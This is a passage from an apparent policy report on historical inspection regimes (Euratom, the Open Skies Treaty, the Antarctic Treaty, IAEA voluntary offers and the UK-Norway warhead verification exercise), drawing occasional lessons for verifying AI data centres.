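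The exemption therefore applies only to particular material, and a nuclear-armed state cannot use it to close its whole nuclear industry to inspectors. Suppose a French plant holds ten tonnes of enriched uranium for power stations, and the government decides to turn one tonne into submarine fuel. Inspectors can account for all ten tonnes until the special processing begins. They then see one tonne leave the civil accounts and can keep checking the other nine. They cannot find out whether the withdrawn tonne went into a submarine, or how much military material France already has.

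Moving that tonne would not necessarily break the treaty either. Article 77 requires the Commission to check that material is not diverted from the use its owner declared, and a nuclear-armed state may declare a military use. Euratom can catch a French company that secretly removes civil uranium, but it does not limit the French arsenal. This is why Mildenstein says the treaty is not a classical non-proliferation instrument.

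Even with this gap, inspectors learn more about France's civil industry than they would under the NPT alone. The IAEA inspects only certain civil installations in France, under a voluntary agreement, whereas Euratom covers all French nuclear material in peaceful use. A Spanish or German member of the Commission's staff may inspect a French plant, so this is a form of inspection by outsiders, though they come from allied states. Euratom can compel inspection only while a state remains a member. Britain had the same arrangement as France until it left Euratom. Its own regulator, ONR, now supervises British operators and helps the IAEA with its work, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*.

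A similar line between civilian and military use would be harder to draw for AI. Euratom stops checking nuclear material only after it has been physically processed or moved to a military site. A data centre can switch its chips from commercial to military work without altering or moving them, so inspectors might see nothing to record.

### The fuel plant at Lingen

The Commission used one of its stronger sanctions in 1990, over a mistake at Advanced Nuclear Fuels' fuel plant in Lingen, West Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), on 8 May workers took a box of uranium pellets out of a pair of containers and then left the containers outside, near the store for empty ones. Three other boxes, with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material, were still inside.

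Three days later another employee loaded the containers onto a lorry with a shipment of empty ones. The employee in charge noticed the labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marked "empty". The containers went by air from Luxembourg to Seattle and then by road to the parent company's plant at Richland in Washington State. Staff there found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and the Lingen company told the Commission the next day. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of the uranium.

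The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. It still considered the breach too serious for a warning, because the company had exported a significant quantity of enriched uranium without declaring it and a series of careless errors had gone unchecked. Eleven weeks after the company's report, the Commission decided to place the company under administration for four months.

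The administrators served from 21 August to 21 December 1990, according to an order of the European Court of Justice. They had access to every document and office and could give instructions to management, but only on safeguards. They were to correct the company's internal rules and supervise how staff applied them. The company sued the Commission, and Mildenstein cites the 1993 judgment as authority that the Commission may act against past as well as continuing infringements.

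This was a strong response to an accident, and the Commission could act without waiting for West Germany to punish the company. The case is less impressive as a test of detection, because a worker in Washington State discovered the shipment and the Commission learned of it from the company it later punished.

### The pond at Sellafield

The dispute at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, was slower and involved a nuclear-armed government. Its B30 pond opened in 1959–60 to store spent fuel under water before reprocessing and took in its last fuel in 1992. In 2004 a minister told Parliament that the pond held many tonnes of fuel, and sludge from corroded fuel, but declined to give itemised quantities for security reasons (Hansard, 2004). Citing a newspaper's account of a Commission document, Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the operator had estimated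 the pond held about 1,300 kilograms of plutonium. At 8 kilograms per significant quantity, that would be enough for more than 160 bombs, although someone would first have to recover the fuel and separate the plutonium.

The Commission said its inspectors had not had full access for five years, according to Public Finance's *UK in court for blocking EU access to Sellafield* (2004). The campaign group Greenpeace, summarising the Commission's draft case, said it referred to continuous breaches since the mid-1980s. On 30 March 2004 the Commission issued a directive to the British government. In *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), the Commission announced that the operator, British Nuclear Fuels, had broken the rules on accounting and on inspectors' access, and that Britain must submit an action plan by 1 June. The plan had to ensure that the pond's contents were properly accounted for and accessible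 for physical checks.

The European Commission's *Nuclear safety at Sellafield* (2004) records that the Commission found Britain's answer inadequate and decided in September to refer the matter to the Court. The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* reports that Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, complained that she had raised the problem in 2000 and seen "no real action" since. A British spokeswoman said the government was surprised and had only just received the detailed list of objections. It is unclear how the court case ended.

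The Commission did punish the Sellafield operator two years later, in a separate procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) warned the company about its accounting and reporting but did not find that any nuclear material had been lost or diverted. The company had four months to correct the faults and six more to prove that the corrections worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The Commission repealed the warning in August 2009, according to its Polish-language summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

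Better legal powers would not have solved the problem at Sellafield. A court could order the operator to admit inspectors to the pond, but they still could not count fuel that had partly turned to sludge. The operator would have to clean up the pond first, which would take years. The uncertainty invited suspicion because Britain had a weapons programme. Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 8778* (2004) reported that Caroline Lucas, a British Green member of the European Parliament, said "nobody knows for certain" whether plutonium or uranium was being diverted to military use. She offered no evidence of diversion, but poor accounts made it hard for Britain to disprove the suggestion.

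### The charge of self-inspection

A government outside Euratom could object that the members were inspecting themselves. The members were neighbours, mostly military allies, with a shared interest in selling nuclear technology and buying fuel. Their inspectors worked for an institution whose treaty also required it to help the nuclear industry grow. If inspectors found a serious discrepancy in West Germany, the Commission might prefer to settle it quietly rather than damage the whole Community's trade.

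Mildenstein answers that the Commission hires inspectors directly, free of influence from member states, and that the Court supervises its powers. She works for the Commission, so she is not neutral, but the record of sanctions gives her view some support. The Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin lists eight decisions against operators from 1990 to 2006, including five against operators in Britain or France. The Commission was evidently willing to find fault with operators in nuclear-armed member states. Its sanctions were mild, however. All except the one at Lingen were warnings, and it left two of the warnings unpublished, one to a French operator and one to a British one. It has since used the same power against a Portuguese research centre, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021).

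These decisions could reassure other Europeans more easily than the rest of the world. The members without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards under the NPT but did not want to give up their own system. At their suggestion, the rules allowed states to make an agreement with the IAEA as a group, and Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members did so in 1973. The agreement gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards in those countries. The IAEA must make independent measurements, while taking account of how effective Euratom's system is. The Commission collects and checks the operators' reports, and tells the IAEA every month how the stocks have changed.

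A protocol to the agreement somewhat reduced the independence. The IAEA was to observe Euratom's inspectors at work wherever doing so would achieve its purpose. At plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, it sent as many inspectors as Euratom did and had them observe. At enrichment plants, and at those with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies formed joint teams. These arrangements led to a good deal of duplicated work and unnecessary expense.

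In April 1992 Euratom and the IAEA agreed on a division of work called the New Partnership Approach. Its principle was "one job, one person", so an inspector from either body could take a measurement for both. They also shared laboratories, training and research, and replaced some visits with equipment. Quality checks were meant to let each body reach its own conclusion from the shared work. This made inspection cheaper but revived part of the original objection, because the IAEA relied more on measurements by Euratom, whose independence was in question. How serious this is depends on how often the IAEA repeats a measurement itself and whether Euratom can predict which ones it will repeat.

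Both systems also focused on declared material. The 1973 agreement allowed special inspections at other locations, but member states resisted them and the IAEA rarely used them. The Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access, has applied in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states since April 2004.

The IAEA's presence is a reasonable answer to the charge for Germany or Italy, where the agency covers all nuclear material alongside Euratom. It is a weaker answer for France, where the IAEA covers only part of the civil industry. Doubts about Euratom's findings matter most in France, yet an outside government that has them often can't get a second opinion.

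### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Euratom and the IAEA had a harder problem with enrichment plants. Centrifuges are connected by pipes in groups called *cascades*, and the uranium gas becomes more enriched as it passes from one machine to the next. European companies were building such plants in the 1970s and did not want inspectors to learn how the machines worked. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalled that inspectors asked to enter the cascade hall at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could work outside the hall, but that left the gaps that later worried the IAEA at Resende. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that such disputes delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

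The project that Walker describes began in November 1980. Its members were the six states with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia), the IAEA and Euratom. After two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). Inspectors would still measure uranium outside the halls, but they could also make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade areas each year.

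The limit on visits protected operators by reducing what inspectors could learn about the technology and how often they disturbed the plant. Because visits came without warning, an operator could not rearrange the pipes between them without risking discovery. Inspectors could check the pipes while the centrifuges stayed closed, as in Brazil's later settlement at Resende.

A simple calculation shows why a few visits can be useful. Suppose an operator needs *d* days to carry out a forbidden operation, and inspectors make *n* visits on random days of the year. Then:

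*chance of at least one visit during the operation = 1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ*

With six visits a year, a 30-day operation has about a 40% chance of coinciding with at least one visit, and a 90-day operation about an 82% chance. Twelve visits would raise the 30-day figure to about 64%. These illustrative figures assume that inspectors recognise the change when they see it and that the operator cannot undo it while they are waiting to be let in. An operator who could finish in a day would run little risk of detection even with twelve visits.

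The states with the most to keep secret helped to write these rules. That made the rules acceptable to them, but it may also have kept inspectors' access narrower than the IAEA would have chosen alone. Still, the owners of the technology had previously allowed no access to the halls, and they let inspectors in once they could limit how often inspectors came and what they saw.

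## How the Open Skies Treaty shared out inspection rights among states

Euratom sends the same body of inspectors to all its members, whereas the Open Skies Treaty, signed in March 1992, had its members inspect one another. Each could make a set number of flights over the others in unarmed aircraft with cameras, and had to accept a set number over its own territory. At its largest, the treaty had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and countries as small as Iceland and Slovenia. It is one of the fullest examples of rotating national teams, and both nuclear superpowers had to admit them for nearly nineteen years. However, the teams inspected only from the air and could not see inside buildings.

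### Eisenhower's offer and Moscow's refusal

The idea dates from a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He presented the exchange as protection against surprise attack and as a first step towards wider inspection. He also admitted that no known method of inspection could make certain that a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

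Moscow refused, claiming that the Americans would use the flights for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). At Geneva the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated his government's proposal for control posts at places such as ports and railway junctions. The American offer was partly a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. It was also meant to reduce Soviet military secrecy, according to *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 plan and its later revival. The Soviet objection therefore had some substance, because under equal terms the state that had hidden more would have given up more.

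President George H. W. Bush revived the plan in May 1989 and extended it to every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two Cold War alliances. The Soviet government hesitated again, but a new Russian government agreed in 1992. The treaty took effect only in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

### One flight, from notice to photograph

Suppose Norway wants to photograph military bases in north-west Russia. Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Global Affairs Canada, 2002), Norway must notify Russia at least 72 hours before its team arrives and tell all the other members at the same time. The notice includes the aircraft, the team and the approximate distance of the flight, but need not include the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will insist on supplying the aircraft.

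When the Norwegians land, Russian officials check that the cameras, which must not operate on the way in, are still covered. They can then examine the aircraft and its instruments. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) describes an inspection in which the hosts nearly take the aircraft apart.

The Norwegian team now submits its planned route. The flight may pass over any point in Russia, including airspace that is normally closed, but must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. The aircraft may not circle over one spot. Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for instance because of bad weather, but its changes must not prevent the team from observing any place. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after Norway submitted the plan, Norway can cancel the flight without using up its quota. Otherwise the aircraft takes off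 at least 24 hours after Norway submitted the plan and must finish the flight within 96 hours of the team's arrival.

Russia would therefore have at least four days' warning of the flight and one day's warning of the route. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, pointed out that the notice gives a host time to suspend a sensitive exercise. A host could also move a few vehicles into a shed, but it could hardly hide an airfield or a tank division in that time, and the treaty was meant to reveal those.

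The treaty limits what the instruments can show. *Ground resolution* is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture.

| Instrument | Sharpest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanner, which records heat | 50 centimetres |
| Radar, which works through cloud and at night | 3 metres |

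At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a tank from a truck. With most cameras, the resolution depends on how high the aircraft is flying:

*ground resolution = resolution in the test × flying height ÷ height in the test*

A camera that resolved 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres in its test would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres. The treaty therefore sets a minimum height for each camera, and the host can forbid its use if bad weather or an emergency forces the aircraft below that height. All members have the right to take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors before it makes observation flights. The sensors must also be commercially available to every member.

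Russia can send two monitors and an interpreter on the Norwegian flight, plus one monitor for each station from which the crew operates sensors. A small aircraft on a short flight need carry only the interpreter and the first two monitors. The crew may not transmit the images during the flight or carry equipment for collecting other electronic signals. After landing, the team seals the film in the presence of both sides. If Norway develops it at home, two Russian officials may watch.

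When Norway flies over Russia, Russia is entitled to a copy of the images. Within seven days of leaving Russia, Norway sends every member a report on where and when it used each sensor, and any member can then request copies of the images at its own expense. Slovenia could get the same photographs of a Russian base as Norway without sending anyone to Russia.

### How the treaty divided the flights

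A state's *passive quota* is the number of flights it must accept in a year. Its *active quota*, the number it may carry out, cannot exceed its passive quota. New START also capped inspections, but its only members were the United States and Russia, while Open Skies had to divide a limited number of flights among many states that mostly wanted to observe the same few countries.

Flight rights were also reciprocal, so if Russia had the right to make two flights over Norway, Norway had the right to make two over Russia. This stopped a large state from observing a small one without being observed in return. No member could use more than half of another's passive quota (the flights that country had to accept each year), or make more than half of its own flights over one country, with halves rounded up. This kept one state from taking all the flights over Russia.

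The treaty's annex sets a shared passive quota of 42 flights for Russia and Belarus, which formed a group. The United States has the same quota. The first allocation of flights was deliberately smaller than the full quotas, because members had to accept only three-quarters of them in the early years.

| | United States | Norway | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights it must accept in a year | 42 | 7 | 2 |
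| Most flights it could make in a year | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| Most it could make over Russia and Belarus | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Flights over Russia and Belarus in the first allocation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Russian and Belarusian flights over it in the first allocation | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The quotas roughly followed the size of each country, though Canada, which is larger than the United States, had to accept only 12 flights, as many as Germany or Italy. The treaty also limited the length of each flight, with lower limits for small countries. An aircraft starting from Washington could cover 4,900 kilometres over the United States, while one starting from Lisbon could cover 1,200 over Portugal.

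Most members flew far fewer missions than their quotas allowed. In 2009 the United States made 13 of the 42 flights it was allowed, 12 of them over Russia. The quotas mattered more as a promise to the host state, because they set in advance how many flights it could be required to accept. They also made flights routine, so a flight did not imply an accusation the way a challenge inspection did.

### What small states could see

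The first allocation provided for 28 flights over Russia and Belarus. Members other than the United States held 20 of these, including one each for Denmark and Poland. A Danish or Polish team could choose its own route over a nuclear-armed state that neither country could have inspected under the missile treaties.

A state could also join another state's flight. Each participating state used up one of its own active flights, but the flight counted as only one visit for the host. The Polish newspaper NCzas reported in *Ruszyły kontrolne obserwacje. Amerykanie latają nad Rosją, a Rosjanie nad Kanadą* (2019) that a Hungarian aircraft flew over Russia in July 2019 with American and Canadian military personnel in its crew and Russian officers also on board. In the same week, a Russian aircraft flew over the Canadian Arctic while Canadians monitored it.

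Sharing also reduced costs. Observation aircraft are expensive to buy and maintain, even for a rich country. The United States used converted airliners from the 1960s, and in 2017 it failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia. Congress later set aside nearly $150 million for two replacements. A government that could not afford such an aircraft could borrow one, join an ally's flight or buy the pictures.

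Images of this kind were most useful to states without satellites, as Amy Woolf, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress (Woolf 2019). She added that the United States would benefit indirectly from a more secure Europe. In *How to Save the Open Skies Treaty*, Jankowski (2020) calls the flights an important way for smaller states to monitor powerful neighbours, especially Russia. He was a Polish diplomat at NATO, so he wrote on behalf of one of Russia's neighbours.

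Bell and Wier argue that many allies would dislike relying on American intelligence instead of the flights, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Open Skies images were harder to dispute, because the observed state had its own people on the aircraft and held a copy of the images, and they were easier to share than secret satellite images. In 2014 the United States and its allies photographed Russian forces on more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia, and European governments could share the results without the usual delays.

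Small states gained much less access to the United States. Every member had the right to request flights there, but in the first allocation only Russia and Belarus received any. The other members were mostly American allies or hoped to become allies, and preferred to use their few flights elsewhere. Bell and Wier count 1,426 flights by the end of 2018, of which more than 500 were flown over Russia by the United States and its allies. They also report that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. Outsiders with equal rights to inspect both powers therefore inspected Russia but inspected the United States very little.

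### Quarrels over Kaliningrad, Georgia and Hawaii

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to a total of 500 kilometres. Russian officials said that a Polish aircraft had endangered civil aviation there that year. Bell and Wier describe flights that zigzagged across the territory and caused problems for air traffic control. Other members replied that the treaty contained no such limit and that the restriction kept them from seeing much of an important military area. Davis records in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to make a joint flight of 505 kilometres in February 2020. By then the US government was openly considering leaving the treaty.

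The dispute near Georgia was over whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway Georgian regions, were independent states. Russia recognised them as independent after its war with Georgia in 2008. Because neither belonged to the treaty, Russia applied the ten-kilometre rule and from 2010 banned flights along its border with them. Georgia and most other members regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a treaty member. In 2012 Georgia closed its airspace to Russian observation flights. Russia offered in 2018 to lift its ban if Georgia allowed those flights again, but the two sides reached no agreement.

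That quarrel stopped all regular flights in 2018. Members had to agree by consensus each year on how to distribute the quotas, and Georgia refused to support any plan for 2018 that included a Russian flight over its territory, as BITS (2018), a German security research centre, explains. The treaty provided that the previous year's distribution would continue for a state whose share was in dispute, but this did not prevent the stoppage.

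The United States answered Russia's limits with some of its own. In 2017 it announced a limit on the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, home of its Pacific Fleet, and ended overnight accommodation for Russian crews at two air bases. It also restricted flights over missile defence sites in Alaska. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American observation aircraft could use. In 2019 Russia refused to let an American-Canadian team fly over a large military exercise, citing flight safety, and said the Americans had turned down another time slot.

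Each restriction reduced the other side's access without settling the original complaint. American officials disagreed about how serious the breaches were. In its public reports, the State Department expressed serious concerns for twelve years before it formally declared Russia in violation in 2018. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies*, General Joseph Dunford, the most senior American officer, told senators that the treaty should not continue if Russia failed to comply, but that the best outcome would be to bring Russia back into compliance.

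### The argument over digital cameras

Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras on one of its larger observation aircraft. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia might be able to process digital images to gain an unfair advantage. The concern was that software could extract more from a digital file than analysts could from film, even though the camera obeyed the 30-centimetre limit. The Trump administration later accused Moscow of having "weaponized" the treaty to identify critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe as targets, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

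Supporters of the treaty answered that Russia could buy better pictures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that commercial satellites already offered a resolution of 25 centimetres. Russia could process satellite images with the same software as the images from its treaty flights, which every other member could buy. The United States authorised a flight with the new cameras in June 2016. In September 2018 it blocked approval of another Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but later approved it. Bell and Wier say that no member ever tried to use forbidden technology on a flight.

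This reply is fairly convincing about the cameras, but it raises a second objection, that the United States gained little from its own flights if satellites already showed so much. Bell and Wier answer that a state can choose an aircraft's route, while a satellite follows a fixed orbit, and Davis adds that cloud can block a satellite's view. Bell and Wier also claim that the flights gave hosts only a day's notice, against three or four days for a satellite. This comparison is too generous to the flights, since the host knew several days ahead that a team was coming. The better argument for the flights is political, because the observed state's own officials were there as witnesses, and a satellite picture from a private company or an American agency has no such witnesses.

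### The two exits

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November. Ten NATO members and two partner countries said they shared its concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would stay. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned of a new imbalance. Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

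The treaty's open distribution of images had worked while both the United States and Russia belonged to it. Once the United States left, Russia's remaining partners were mostly American allies, and Russia suspected that they would pass pictures of its bases to Washington. It asked them for a legally binding promise to keep the data among members and for written confirmation that it could still fly over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European members rejected the demand on 30 December 2020 but offered to keep talking.

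Two weeks later Russia announced that it would leave too. Its foreign ministry said the American exit had upset the "balance of interests" among the members, according to Levant News' *Russia withdraws from Open Skies Treaty after US departure* (2021). The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. The remaining 32 members can no longer fly over either country, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

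The flights go on without them. Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced three over its territory between May and September 2026:

- Germany would fly in May with representatives of Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026).
- In June a Turkish aircraft would carry delegations from Turkey, Britain and Slovakia, according to RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026).
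- Romania planned a September flight with Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Spain and Portugal, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026).

Under these plans, fourteen states could share in three observation visits to Bosnia. The system for sharing inspections still works, but it no longer covers the United States and Russia, the two states that most of the others had joined the treaty to watch or to be protected by.

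### Inspection without quotas in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shares out inspection rights more simply. Each consultative party, a member with a vote on how to run the treaty, may appoint observers from its own nationals. These observers have complete freedom of access to all parts of Antarctica at any time, including every station and its equipment. There are no quotas, and the host cannot choose which country inspects it. New Zealand may inspect an American or Russian station on the same terms as the United States or Russia may inspect New Zealand's.

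Wan and colleagues give the Antarctic Treaty 17.35 out of 100 for the strength of its verification, against 36.47 for Open Skies. The low score seems to reflect how few institutions and procedures support the right to inspect. For example, no schedule ensures that anyone visits a particular station. The score is a poor guide to access, which is much wider in Antarctica than under most arms control agreements.

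The Soviet Union accepted these terms only four years after it rejected Eisenhower's flights, most likely because it had very little to hide in Antarctica. The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there, so an inspector would find scientists, fuel and instruments and learn almost nothing about how to fight the Soviet Union. The treaty also set aside disputes over who owned the territory, so admitting a foreign inspector did not weaken anyone's claim.

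Distance also protected the hosts, because inspectors need ships or aircraft to reach Antarctic stations and few were likely to come even with an unlimited right. Only consultative parties have that right. Apart from the twelve original signatories, a state becomes one only by doing substantial research in Antarctica, which poor countries can seldom afford. Letting more than thirty states photograph bases in Russia or the United States without limit would have been a much heavier burden, and probably neither government would have signed without a cap on flights.

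### What taking turns requires

In a rotation, the inspecting states differ in skill and wealth, and the host trusts some of them less than others. Open Skies dealt with this largely by setting common rules for equipment. Every aircraft had to pass the same certification, so Russia did not have to assess separately what an American team and a Danish team might be carrying. If it was still worried, it could supply its own aircraft. The 30-centimetre limit also prevented a rich state from using a routine visit to try out its best spy camera. As a result, inspectors always worked with less than the best technology, and any improvement needed every member's agreement.

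Sharing the images reduced the advantage of the states that flew most often and let other governments check accusations for themselves. But a host that shares data with thirty governments has to consider where each of them might send it. Russia's exit shows that a rule against passing data on needs to cover former members too, particularly when members belong to alliances.

Fixed quotas let a host plan for visits and accept them without loss of face. The weak point was the yearly negotiation over who would use the quotas, which let Georgia and Russia stop flights between countries that had no part in their dispute. A rotation for AI sites would have the same weakness if its members had to agree on a new timetable every year. It would be safer to keep the old timetable in force for everyone until they agreed on a new one.

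## How states without nuclear weapons have inspected states with them

States without nuclear weapons have inspected the five nuclear-weapon states only in limited ways. The IAEA, whose inspectors come from many countries, visits a few civil sites that the five have volunteered. Since 2008, experts from Norway and other countries have practised inspecting nuclear warheads, using stand-ins for the real ones. No state has yet dismantled a real warhead under foreign supervision.

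### President Johnson's pledge

In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to the one-sided inspections in the draft NPT. They feared that interruptions and the loss of trade secrets would put their companies at a disadvantage against American and British competitors. By the end of the year their objections had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a State Department history and text of the arrangement that followed.

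On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He promised to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. These offers helped bring West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries into the treaty. All five nuclear-weapon states now have voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA.

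Carrying out the pledge in full would have required the IAEA to double its spending on safeguards, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or mattered in international competition, and West Germany, Italy and Japan supported the idea. So some of the states that had complained of unequal treatment agreed to limit inspections of the United States, largely to save the agency money.

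### What the five states have opened

The American agreement took effect in December 1980. The United States alone decides which sites to list as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone decides which of those to inspect, though it must avoid treating similar American companies differently. At the chosen sites, inspectors follow the same procedures as at a similar plant in Germany or Japan. The IAEA can also require other listed sites to submit designs and accounts without routinely inspecting them.

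The first list had more than 200 sites. In 1981 the IAEA chose two power reactors, a fuel plant and an old research reactor that held plutonium. About every two years until 1988, it switched to a different fuel plant and two different power reactors. By the end of 1984 every commercial plant that made fuel for American power reactors had come under full inspection or the reporting rules. IAEA inspectors also made unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, until the United States cancelled the project in 1985.

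These inspections reached only a small part of the industry. More than 250 sites licensed by the NRC, the American civil nuclear regulator, have appeared on the list since 1980, and the IAEA has inspected twelve of them. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, gives the sites in all five states that were under IAEA safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2021:

| State | Sites |
|---|---|
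| China | a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant |
| France | a fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | a storage site |
| United Kingdom | an enrichment plant and two storage sites |
| United States | a storage site |

That makes eleven of the more than 1,300 sites the IAEA covers worldwide. The agency does not publish how often its inspectors visit these eleven. Euratom inspects much more of the French civil nuclear industry than the IAEA does.

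The United States may also take a site off its list if the site becomes involved in national security work, and it may move nuclear material from an inspected site to one closed to inspectors. For example, if the IAEA were monitoring five tonnes of plutonium in an American store, the government could remove one tonne for military use without breaking the agreement, as long as it followed the agreed procedure. The IAEA (2023) reported no sign of undeclared withdrawals in the five states during 2022, but this finding covers only material removed from the selected sites without following the procedure.

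The voluntary offers have been almost entirely symbolic as a limit on military power. They did more to answer the commercial complaint, which ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* gives as the reason the five states made them. American fuel companies bore some of the same burdens as their foreign competitors in the 1980s. But the offers probably achieved most before any inspector arrived, by making the NPT easier for industrial states to accept. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The American offer has not grown stronger in that way, since the IAEA had four American sites under full safeguards in 1981 and one on the 2021 list.

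### Secret material and the Trilateral Initiative

In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. It then did so with highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. The IAEA could now inspect former military stocks, but its usual measurements did not suit weapon parts, because they would reveal the amount of material and its isotopes, which can be secret.

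From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way around this in the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to show how the agency could verify weapons material in secret forms, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015). This would have given the IAEA, which has inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states, a role in checking both nuclear superpowers. The three parties worked on legal terms and on equipment that would hide the secret measurements, but neither the United States nor Russia ever submitted secret material for inspection.

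### Norway plays the nuclear power

In 2005 Britain offered to work on disarmament checks with any state that had no nuclear weapons, and Norway accepted. From 2007 four Norwegian laboratories worked with the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) calls this the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to research disarmament checks together.

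Britain and Norway swapped roles so that Britain would not have to reveal anything secret. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-weapon state with ten "Odin" bombs left to dismantle. Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to verify the dismantling of one bomb. The teams held a preparatory visit in December 2008 and the main exercise in June 2009, both in a mock weapons plant in Norway. The bomb's core was a cobalt-60 source, which is radioactive but cannot be used to make a nuclear explosive.

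The hosts used strict managed access. They took the inspectors' phones and watches, covered sensitive objects and marked areas that the inspectors could not enter. Inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the end of each visit. In the high-security area, Torland's staff took the measurements with Torland's instruments while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors could use their own equipment only in an office outside that area.

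The inspectors wanted to establish a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of where the bomb's core had been. They searched the rooms for hidden radioactive material and then sealed containers and possible exits. They added glue containing glitter to each seal, and the glitter set in a random pattern that the hosts would find hard to copy. By flicking between old and new photographs of a seal, the inspectors could see whether anyone had replaced it. This worked well, although some seals peeled off painted walls and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had too few staff, and some inspectors were able to make measurements unsupervised.

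The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the object declared as an Odin bomb had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that it was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the *initialization problem*. A real government could hand over a dummy containing some plutonium, let inspectors follow it into storage, and keep the bomb. Torland supplied documents about the bomb's history, but it had written them itself.

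The imaginary treaty was one-sided, because Torland had no right to inspect Luvania. The hosts felt that this, and having invited the inspectors, slightly weakened their negotiating position. The inspectors also came to feel pressure as they realised that other governments would scrutinise their conclusions. If Torland refused a request, Luvania could only report that it was not satisfied, whereas a rival nuclear power could retaliate by closing its own bases to inspectors.

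### How an information barrier works

An *information barrier* is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Norway and Britain designed one together, and each built a prototype. It works as follows:

1. The host presents a closed container and declares what kind of radioactive material is inside.
2. A detector outside the container records the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies.
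3. An electronic unit compares the measurements with a test that both sides agreed in advance.
4. A green light shows that the material has passed the test. A red light shows that the declared material is absent or that there is too little of it.
5. The unit deletes the measurements.

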